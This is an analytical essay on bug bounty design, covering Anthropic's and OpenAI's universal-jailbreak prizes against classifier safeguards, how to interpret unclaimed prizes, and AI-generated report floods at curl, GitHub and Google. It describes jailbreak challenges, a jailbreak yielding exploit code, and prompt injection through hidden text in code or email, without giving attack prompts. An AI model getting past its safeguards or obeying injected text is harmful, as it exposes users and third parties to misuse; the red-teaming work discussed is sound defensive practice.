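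The researchers then ran regressions on 54 programmes. When the length of the rules was the only variable, each additional 100 words was associated with about 18 more resolved bugs. This fell to 9 after they controlled for the average bounty, the programme's age and the popularity of the company's website, and to about 1, which is indistinguishable from zero, after they also controlled for whether the rules had particular clauses. A clause about duplicates was associated with 47 more resolved bugs, and a clause about public disclosure with 60 more.

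This suggests that the content of the rules matters more than their length, but it is weak evidence that adding a clause brings in more reports. A company that explains how it treats duplicates may also answer faster and pay more reliably, which would attract hunters by itself. The regression with these clauses has 10 explanatory variables for only 54 programmes, and Laszka and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. They also counted resolved bugs, not the share of reports that were valid, so their study can't show whether clearer exclusions reduce the number of worthless reports, which is the main reason to write them.

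The average text scored 39.6 on a standard readability scale, roughly the level of a reader with some college education, and the score had no significant relationship with the number of bugs resolved. But such scores depend on the length of words and sentences, so two short, simple clauses can score as easy to read even if they contradict each other, as Anthropic's zero-day limits do.

Ten of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees recalled frustrating experiences with imprecise scopes. Two said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid an argument about whether it counts. A company can't tell from its records how many reports it loses this way. Clearer wording won't always help, since one hunter admitted to sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope.

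Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic among the nine companies that did most to encourage AI reports, but they studied the policies' contents, not their results. They recommend research on how different policies affect the reporting and repair of AI flaws. Anthropic could do a little of this research with its own records. If it stated plainly that data leaks caused by prompt injection are in scope, it could compare how often staff wrongly closed such reports before and after the change, with reports under unchanged clauses as a control.

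## Prizes for universal jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties, but both pay for universal ones, which work across many questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000. OpenAI offers $50,000, almost seven times the maximum in its public safety bounty.

In the private bounty that Anthropic announced in August 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge in February 2025, a two-person team found one within a week. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results. What an unclaimed prize shows about a safeguard depends mostly on how much skilled effort people put into trying to win it, and companies rarely report that effort in detail.

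### Why companies pay for universal jailbreaks

Google's objections to paying for jailbreaks are weaker for the universal ones that Anthropic and OpenAI want to find. Most of these bounties concern help with biological or chemical weapons, where the possible harm is much more severe and falls on people who never used the model. A dependable method is also far more useful to an attacker than one forbidden answer. Anthropic notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that takes several.

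Each bounty also tests a particular safeguard, which the company can change. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard its bounties test, a set of separate AI systems that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic writes a list of rules, which might allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. Claude then generates many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a hunter finds a way through, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude itself. This retraining is closer to fixing a bug than to teaching a model to behave better in general, though a variation of the attack may still get past the new version.

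Staff can check success against a fixed set of questions. A bug hunter has to get detailed answers to all of them with one method, which avoids arguments about whether a single answer was harmful enough. Staff must still decide whether the method is new, since Anthropic pays only for new ones.

In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The two sides could have settled most of this dispute quickly if they had agreed on a fixed set of test questions and had a record of the conversations.

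### Anthropic's private bounties

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when it announced a new one in August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the new bounty covered a safeguard that the company had not yet released. It has since raised the maximum reward twice and moved the bounty to models that people already use:

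| Announced | What hunters attacked | Maximum reward | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| May 2025 | Updated, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | None when the round closed |
| Continuing, terms as of May 2026 | Classifiers on Anthropic's latest, most advanced model | $35,000 | None with the terms |

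The May 2025 round ended on 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic (2025) released Claude Opus 4 and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model.

Testing a safeguard before release lets a company repair it before attackers can try it, but the company may then release something quite different. In the 2024 bounty, hunters had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A filter that blocked everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so the unclaimed prize means little unless one knows how often the filter blocked harmless requests.

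Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused only 0.38% more ordinary requests than Claude did without classifiers. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 4.4% succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against Claude alone. However, these attempts came from a prepared list, whereas a bounty hunter can study each failure and try something new.

In its ongoing bounty program, Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a model with the same classifiers its customers face, so the results are directly relevant to the deployed system. Anthropic also uses the attacks to test whether its monitoring would detect them.

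### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
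|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | About 16 | About 11 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Cleared every question | Nobody with one method | Four winners |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

All 339 participants had passed the first question, so Anthropic may have left people who failed it out of the count. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. The team won the $20,000 prize and another entrant won the $10,000 prize.

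Under the announced terms, the other two would have received nothing, but Anthropic paid them as well, which brought the total to $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, which is low pay for skilled work.

Deciding which methods were universal took some judgement. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently with a single input. Anthropic looked at the overall strategy and called one winner's method borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions.

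Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system, too many for staff to read during the week, so Claude graded the answers by checking how much detail each shared with an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Most participants who ran into grading errors tried again, and staff regraded the attempts of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

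Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got almost immediate feedback from the grader on whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and update the system. But participants had only a week, a limit a criminal wouldn't face.

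Anthropic later wrote that these classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. That description is fair, but the first successful attack came so late that a five-day challenge would have had no winner.

### OpenAI's biological-risk bounties

OpenAI opened its first bounty of this kind in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical safety, which hunters had to clear with one prompt in a fresh chat. OpenAI has run or announced three more rounds since:

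| Testing round | Product | Questions | Main prize | Prize for using several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 to the first | None listed |
| July 2026 onwards | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

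OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required that the jailbreak not trigger OpenAI's moderation. This makes the prize harder to win but a winning entry more informative, because a jailbreak that is detected every time is less dangerous than one that nobody notices.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition but cut the number of questions from ten to five. A method with an independent 70% chance of clearing each question would clear all ten 3% of the time and all five 17% of the time. If the questions are equally hard, the shorter test is therefore easier to pass, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method is universal. OpenAI may have chosen harder questions to compensate.

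In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the main prize and made the bounty continuous, with new models replacing old ones in its scope. It did not say whether anyone had won an earlier round. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had claimed it, or because somebody had and the company wanted more reports like that one.

### Racing for one prize

If a company pays only the first person to finish, everyone else can do the same work for nothing. Suppose n hunters are equally skilled, and each has a chance p of finding a universal jailbreak during the round. Each hunter's chance of being first is:

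(1 − (1 − p)^n) ÷ n

If 20 hunters each have a 10% chance of succeeding and only one can win the prize, each has about a 4.4% chance of winning it. A $25,000 prize is then worth about $1,100 to each hunter on average, compared with $2,500 if the company paid everyone who succeeded.

Someone who joins halfway through does much worse, because they have only half the time left and there is a 63% chance that one of the other 19 entrants has already won. The prize is worth about $300 to them on average, or six hours of work at $50 an hour. OpenAI accepted hunters on a rolling basis in its 2025 and April 2026 rounds, so some of them may have started this late.

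Paying the main prize only once saves the company money, but the company also loses the later findings. Two hunters may get past a safeguard in different ways, and repairing one weakness may leave the other open. In the February challenge, Anthropic learned about four successful attempts because the event continued after the first one. Its continuing bounty pays for each novel universal jailbreak, which gives hunters a reason to keep looking after somebody else has won. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement doesn't limit the $50,000 to the first finder, so OpenAI may also have started paying later finders.

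### What is a partial success worth?

A method that clears seven of ten questions reveals a real weakness but doesn't win the main prize. OpenAI says it may pay smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, but it doesn't specify amounts. The $10,000 prize in its first two rounds was open to narrower methods, but only the first team to clear all ten questions could win it.

These terms can discourage a hunter from reporting a partial success. Suppose a hunter has cleared seven questions and sees a 20% chance of clearing the rest before anyone else does. Continuing is worth $5,000 on average if the prize is $25,000, and $10,000 if the prize doubles to $50,000. Reporting now earns an unknown amount, and OpenAI might then fix the weakness and end the hunter's chance of the full prize. Raising the main prize without raising the partial awards therefore gives hunters more reason to wait.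 OpenAI could avoid this by publishing an amount for each question cleared and letting hunters who accept it keep competing for the full prize on the old version of the safeguard.

Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. This is better for hunters than all-or-nothing payment, but Anthropic does not share its grading rubric and decides awards at its sole discretion.

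A narrow jailbreak can also have serious consequences for the company. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could produce the same results, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

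Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, however reliable it is. Researchers can now submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, but Anthropic did not set reward amounts for the levels. If it did, perhaps starting at $1,000 for level 1 and quadrupling with each level, researchers would know before they started how much a partial success would earn.

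### Vetting and confidentiality

Both companies have good reason to choose participants carefully, because participants receive a list of dangerous questions and may obtain dangerous answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. For ChatGPT agent, it also asked applicants for a brief track record and a 150-word plan.

Requiring applicants to show a track record shrinks the pool of participants. Talented newcomers don't have one, and a company can't tell from its records whom it discouraged from applying. The February challenge required no such application and attracted almost twice as many participants as the private bounty. Anthropic also has an open form, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The form can collect methods people have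 already found, but it doesn't give outsiders the question set or free access to the model.

Confidentiality also puts off academics who need to publish, because they would be giving up the main benefit of the work for a small chance of a prize. OpenAI's agreement for the 2025 rounds covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets participants say that they took part, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy about methods is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but it is harder to see why a company should also keep secret how many people took part, how long they worked and whether anyone won.

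### How to read an unclaimed prize

Suppose hunters find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in H hours is:

e^(−λH)

If H is 3,000 and nobody succeeds, a rate above about one per 1,000 hours is unlikely, because it would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The same method gives an upper limit for tests in which somebody did succeed. The table includes a public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, for which SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the figures:

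| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty announced in August 2024 | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Public bounty for Fable 5, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

The unclaimed Fable 5 prize rules out less than the February challenge does, even though somebody won the challenge. The first two results are also compatible. If the true rate in both had been one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the private bounty would still have had a 44% chance of finding none. Anthropic's private result was therefore not strong evidence that a public challenge would also find none.

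Assuming a steady rate favors the company. In February, all four successes came in the last two days, presumably because people had learned from earlier failures. A test in which 100 people spend ten hours each may therefore be much weaker than one in which ten people spend 100 hours each.

Skill matters even more. Suppose experts find a universal jailbreak once per 200 hours and everyone else once per 20,000 hours. In these illustrative cases, the safeguard and the total effort are the same:

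| Expert hours out of 3,000 | Chance that nobody wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 300 | 19% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1% |

A company that reports only "3,000 hours" could be describing any of these. The number of attempts is an even worse measure. The public bounty for Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds, so a lot of them were probably automated or small variations. That bounty produced two jailbreaks, each for a specific and fairly simple task. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

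Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a broader weakness than the public bounty had, and in less time. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to some tasks with several steps, but not to entire long attacks. The institute warned that the time it took isn't a measure of how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

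The size of the prize also limits what it can show. At $50 an hour, $35,000 pays for 700 hours of work and $50,000 for 1,000. Hunters who expect the search to take longer have no financial reason to start. If the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the February challenge, a prize would have to be about $185,000 to pay for the average search. An unclaimed prize of $50,000 is therefore poor evidence about whether an attacker willing to spend millions would succeed. Anthropic aims only to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Judging progress towards that aim requires knowing how the cost of a successful attack changes from one version to the next.

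OpenAI has not reported how many people took part in its bounties or how many hours they spent, so an unclaimed prize would be almost impossible to interpret. Its work with the UK institute gives some idea of what skilled testers could find in the same products. Between May and August 2025, the institute's staff tested the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, met OpenAI's teams about once a week and used versions that OpenAI had set up for them. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products in response to some of them. Bounty hunters who started with a fresh chat and ten questions had a much harder job, so many weaknesses could have remained even if none of them had won.

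## AI-written reports and the programmes that cut back

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may compete for their jailbreak prizes, but most bug bounties accept reports from anyone. This became a burden once AI tools could write a convincing report in seconds. In 2026, the open-source project curl stopped paying for reports, GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half, and Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme.

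The programmes had different problems. Google blamed invalid reports. curl's reports are now mostly accurate, but there are far more of them than its small team can comfortably handle. GitHub had some of both problems. Filtering out reports of invented flaws does little to help a team that receives too many reports of real ones.

### What a flood of reports costs

AI tools make it easier to find real flaws, and even easier to describe flaws that don't exist. Suppose a hunter values their time at $50 an hour and spends two minutes, or about $1.70 of time, getting a model to write a report. If a valid report earns $2,000, sending it is worthwhile even with a one in 1,200 chance that it is valid. The organisation still has to check every report. If each check costs an illustrative $150, it would spend $180,000 on 1,200 such reports to find one real flaw.

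Even a much smaller drop in quality is costly. At $150 per report, triage costs $750 per valid report if one report in five is valid, and $3,000 if one in twenty is. With a $2,000 reward, the full cost of a valid report rises from $2,750 to $5,000, and the finder receives none of the increase.

The number of reports can also quadruple while the valid share stays the same:

| | Before | Flood of false reports | Flood of true reports |
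|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Valid reports | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Triage | $15,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Triage per valid report | $750 | $3,000 | $750 |
| Rewards at $2,000 each | $40,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | $55,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |

The flood of true reports costs more than twice as much as the flood of false ones, even before any repairs. That may be worth it if the 80 flaws are serious, but not if most of them are trivial. Duplicates take up triage time without revealing a new flaw, and they become more common when many people use similar tools on the same code.

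The $150 is an assumption. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), triaging a Chrome report used to take from 5 minutes to 30 or more. At $100 an hour, that costs roughly $8 to $50 or more, while a report that keeps several engineers busy for a weekend costs thousands.

Triage staff could once treat a clear, well-organised report as some evidence of careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of false AI-written reports, argues that this no longer holds, and that the hard part is now telling whether a well-written report describes a real flaw. The survey also notes that developers fix many flaws without a public record. If a model presents one of those fixed flaws as a new discovery, staff may find nothing to contradict it.

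### curl stops paying

curl is a free program for transferring data, built into phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several milder remedies before he gave up on paying. As LWN reported, he added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, and they answered honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

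The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported that the vast majority of the AI-generated reports curl received were nonsense, and that Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter well known for using AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and on 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

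The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed security flaws at 15–16%, at or slightly above its level in 2024. In May, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Those ratios imply roughly these totals:

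| | Reports per year | Share confirmed | Confirmed flaws per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 80 | About 15% | About 12 |
| 2025 | About 180 | Lower | Unclear |
| Spring 2026, as a yearly rate | Over 365 | 15–16% | About 57 |

The estimate of 57 fits Stenberg's forecasts for the year, which rose from nearly 50 published flaws in April to at least 60 in May. At $150 a report, triage would cost curl about $1,000 per confirmed flaw in both 2024 and 2026, but its yearly bill would rise from about $12,000 to $55,000. Cost per confirmed flaw is therefore a poor measure of the strain on a programme.

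Ending payments may have helped improve the reports, but Stenberg dates the improvement to March, and AI models were getting better at the same time. Developers from 27 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, and they can't all have cancelled a bounty that winter. Chrome kept paying and still received more reports by March than in the whole of 2025, so the number of reports was evidently going to rise with or without payments.

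curl's main shortage is now of people to deal with real problems. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed 12 security flaws, a record for the project. In his May post, *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his time checking reports, writing repairs and explaining them to the public, on top of what was already a working week of 50 hours or more. His wife had begun to worry about his hours.

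Many of the reports that curl doesn't confirm as security flaws describe genuine bugs that an attacker couldn't use. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a security flaw, and that people are too. When someone scanned curl with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, the report listed five "confirmed" ones. curl's security team spent several hours on them and decided that one was a minor security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were documented behaviour.

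### GitHub's two reward tables

GitHub, the site where more than 180 million developers store and share code, first took the less drastic step of tightening its rules. It now requires a working proof of concept, and gives company merchandise instead of cash for minor findings that lead it to change code or documentation. It welcomes AI-assisted research if the hunter has checked the output.

Then GitHub (2026) split its rewards in two, starting on 27 July. Anyone can still earn the public amounts, and hunters with a good record can earn three to four times as much in a permanent invitation-only programme:

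| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub previously paid anyone who reported a critical flaw $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

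GitHub's slogan for the change is "you earn more by submitting better", but the entry rules don't entirely fit it. A hunter who qualifies with seven low-severity findings earns $1,750 for them, $5,250 less than an invited hunter would get. Someone who qualifies with two high-severity findings gives up $30,000. Newcomers therefore give up the least money by qualifying with small flaws, the kind of work GitHub wants to discourage. A newcomer with a critical flaw also has a reason to let an invited friend submit it and share the money, because the reward would be $20,000 higher.

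Still, the design fits what Wang and colleagues found at Google, where veterans supplied more of the valuable bugs after rewards rose. People who stumble on a flaw will probably report it for $2,000 as readily as for $5,000. GitHub is more likely to lose reports from skilled hunters who have never looked for bugs in its products before. Some of Google's best finds came from unusually productive newcomers who arrived after it raised rewards, and GitHub has made its public programme less attractive to people like them.

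GitHub announced the cut at least five days in advance, and reports filed before 27 July kept the old rewards. This was fair to people already in the queue, but it also gave everyone else a reason to file by 26 July, even if their reports were unfinished. An expected increase creates the opposite problem, because it gives people a reason to wait.

GitHub rejects some accurate reports. It describes a common type of attack in which a user chooses to open an attacker's content, for instance by asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, and hidden text in that content hijacks the tool. GitHub considers this the user's responsibility and normally doesn't pay for such reports. The rule surely saves a lot of triage, but developers use AI coding tools to read code and bug reports written by strangers, so GitHub may miss attacks on people who were using the product normally. Google's AI programme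 does pay for reports of text in a stranger's email hijacking an assistant.

### Google's pause and its Chrome rewards

Google's open-source programme covers software such as the Go programming language. It opened in August 2022 with rewards from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). In March 2026, Google began asking for stronger proof in certain tiers, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source code. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) explained that many AI-generated reports contained made-up accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, or described bugs that hardly affected security.

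Six months later, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bug bounty, effective 1 October. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts reports about its other main subject, the security of Google's software supply chain, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google was meanwhile directing researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements instead of reports.

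Google kept paying for reports and was overwhelmed by invalid ones, while curl stopped paying and lost most of its worthless ones. These results can't yet be compared, because invalid reports can include harmless bugs and duplicates as well as false claims. About 85% of curl's reports also turn out not to be security flaws, so Google's complaint could describe curl's reports too. A comparison would require Google to publish how many of its invalid reports fell into each category.

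Google changed its Chrome programme's rewards twice in six months. In spring, it cut the base reward to $500 for a memory-safety flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their former level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google's tools could already explain a bug and suggest a repair, so the company wanted short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the problem.

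Those tools had also become good at finding bugs. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. An outside report is worth much less to Google if its own software would have found the same bug a week later.

In October, Google put the base reward back up to $2,000. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, lists several other increases:

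| Finding in Chrome | Reward from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaw, base reward | $2,000 |
| Medium-severity flaw unrelated to memory | $2,000 |
| Controlled read, or a crash, in one of three important parts of the browser | $4,000 |
| Controlled write | Up to $20,000 |

A controlled write lets an attacker choose what to change in the computer's memory, which is often a large step towards taking over the browser. A report of one can now earn ten times the base reward. Google therefore raised the reward for simple memory flaws but kept most of the money for those that are hard to exploit. The quick reversal suggests that the spring cuts went too far.

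Google applied the new amounts to reports filed after 30 April that were still awaiting evaluation. This is less generous than OpenAI's back-payment, which also covered bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. Under Google's rule, a hunter whose August report was evaluated before the change could have earned $500, while another who reported a similar flaw on the same day but was still waiting got $2,000.

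### Remedies and whom they shut out

Programmes usually start by requiring a working proof of concept. This removes entirely invented reports, but a proof of concept no longer shows that the hunter has worked hard. Stenberg notes that producing one used to be a complicated part of the job and now takes "just a prompt or two". Its main benefit today is that it can be tested automatically. Sophos recommends running the submitted attack on a clean copy of the product to confirm or reject the claim before an engineer sees it.

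A strict proof requirement shuts out people who notice something wrong but can't exploit it. Uzonyi's report about ChatGPT, which triage staff closed because they couldn't reproduce the problem, would have failed that requirement. Getting proof can also put customers' data at risk, which is why programmes have traditionally told hunters to stop as soon as they have slight evidence of a flaw. Sophos thinks companies will have to give trusted researchers a controlled way to go further.

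Chrome's automated triage system discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, adds details such as its severity and the version that introduced it, and sends the report to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month.

The main drawback of screening reports with software is that it makes mistakes. Take the flood of false reports in the earlier table, with 20 valid reports among 400. Suppose software rejects 80% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. Engineers then read 95 reports, of which 19 are valid, and triage costs $750 per valid report again (95 × $150 ÷ 19), not counting the software. But the company misses one of the 20 real flaws. The savings are worth it if that flaw is minor, but not if it exposes every customer's files, so rejected hunters need a way to reach a person. Software will probably miss the most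 unusual flaws most often, because it will recognise familiar kinds more easily.

Automation could be especially useful for flaws in language models, because a machine can repeat an unreliable attack hundreds of times overnight. Such easy repetition would weaken OpenAI's best argument for requiring prompt injections to work half the time.

Reputation limits apply to the sender instead of the report. Under GitHub's new rule, hunters whose HackerOne record is too weak get up to four submissions while they build one. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid, roughly the current average at curl, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the four is valid (1 − 0.85⁴). At 5%, the chance is 19%. Many honest beginners will therefore use up their allowance without submitting a valid report, while anyone willing to open ten accounts gets 40 attempts. Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that farm submissions,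 but curl's experience shows that bans have little effect if new accounts are free.

A deposit would make each attempt cost something. Suppose hunters pay D with each report and get it back only if the report is valid. If the reward is R and the chance of validity is v, a report that cost nothing to write is worth sending only when:

v × R > (1 − v) × D

For a $2,000 reward and a 1% chance of success, a deposit of just over $20 is enough to make submitting a report lose money on average. Someone with a 20% chance would still expect to gain about $384. For a $30,000 reward, the deposit would have to exceed $300 to deter the same 1% attempt, which is a lot of money for a student or a hunter in a poor country. Honest hunters would also lose deposits on duplicates they couldn't have known about, so a programme should at least refund those. None of the organisations discussed here appears to have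 tried deposits, and these calculations don't show how many good hunters would go elsewhere.

Sophos mentions an idea that began half as a joke, in which a company plants plausible but fake flaws and watches for reports of them. Anyone who reports one has probably submitted an AI tool's output without checking it. The trap would also catch careless beginners, so it seems better to use it to decide whose reports to read last than to ban people.

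Invitation-only access is the most reliable way to shorten the queue of reports, but it excludes everyone the company hasn't heard of. Some public access is still worth keeping, because participants in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge found a universal jailbreak and those in its earlier private bounty didn't, although the two programmes tested different versions of the safeguard.

Ending payment mainly shuts out professionals, who can't afford to do long searches unpaid. curl may lose little by this, because its last high-severity flaw dates from October 2023 and every flaw found since has been of low or medium severity. A company whose products still contain critical flaws would be taking a much bigger risk, because in Google's data, pay had the strongest effect on reports of the most valuable bugs. A hunter who can't sell such a flaw to the company may sell it to somebody else.

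Little research compares these remedies directly. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, calls for decisions that are more consistent and easier to explain. That would help honest hunters learn from a rejection, but it wouldn't discourage people who submit reports in bulk without reading them.

All of these remedies are meant to reduce the number of reports or speed up their review, but none repairs a flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies have funded since 2012, spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). HackerOne, which runs it, paused submissions in spring 2026 while it looked for a better approach. When AI makes flaws easier to find, the 80/20 split is hard to justify for open-source projects. Stenberg has asked the companies that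 use curl to pay for more developers.

### The case for paying more

If AI tools make minor flaws easy to find, a programme can reasonably pay less for those and more for flaws that still take skill, rather than only cutting rewards. GitHub's invitation-only table and Chrome's October rewards both do this to some extent. On 2 November 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new top reward for deep design flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in Google's cloud. OpenAI raised its security rewards the same day, including those for medium-severity flaws.

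Google's 2024 increase is the best evidence for raising rewards, but it came before the surge in AI-written reports. A larger reward also makes worthless reports more attractive to submit. In the example of the two-minute report, raising the reward from $2,000 to $10,000 lowers the break-even chance of success from one in 1,200 to one in 6,000. Programmes that offer higher rewards therefore need a good filter for reports, and hunters who already have a reputation are the most likely to get past it.

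Companies also disagree about what a good report should contain. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that analysis and guidance on fixes will become more valuable because they save the recipient work. Google now strongly encourages hunters to include a proposed fix with most Android reports. For Chrome, it wants only the reproducer and a few supporting files because its software can do the rest. A small open-source project without such software would presumably value the fix most.

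The case for paying more would be stronger if AI-assisted hunters were finding a larger share of the serious flaws, but the evidence is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a headline on 30 September 2026 that, according to Google, flaws found with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, which is a severe kind of flaw. However, the comparison may include flaws that companies found in their own products. In early 2026, Google's AI system found, without an outside hunter, a bug more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker read files on a Chrome user's computer.

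Michael Skelton, who runs operations at Bugcrowd, told Sophos that the crowd of hunters now includes many more people who use AI carelessly and send low-value reports. Skilled hunters, he said, find one way around a permission check and then use AI to look for the same mistake across all of a customer's websites. Flaws that a programme once took years to uncover now appear within hours or days. These can be serious, but many will share a cause, and under a rule like Anthropic's those would earn a single reward.

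curl's record points the other way. Every one of the hundreds of reports it received in the months before Stenberg wrote *ignore the slop* involved AI to some extent, so AI-assisted hunters now supply essentially all of its confirmed flaws. Yet up to May, at least, none of its recent flaws was severe. That may reflect decades of careful work on curl more than any weakness in the tools. Wang and colleagues list the effect of AI on the discovery of high-value bugs as an open question. A programme in curl's position can no longer answer it by comparing reports written with and without AI, because it has none of the latter. It could still count how many serious flaws it confirms for each hour its staff spend on triage, and follow that number as the tools and the rewards change.
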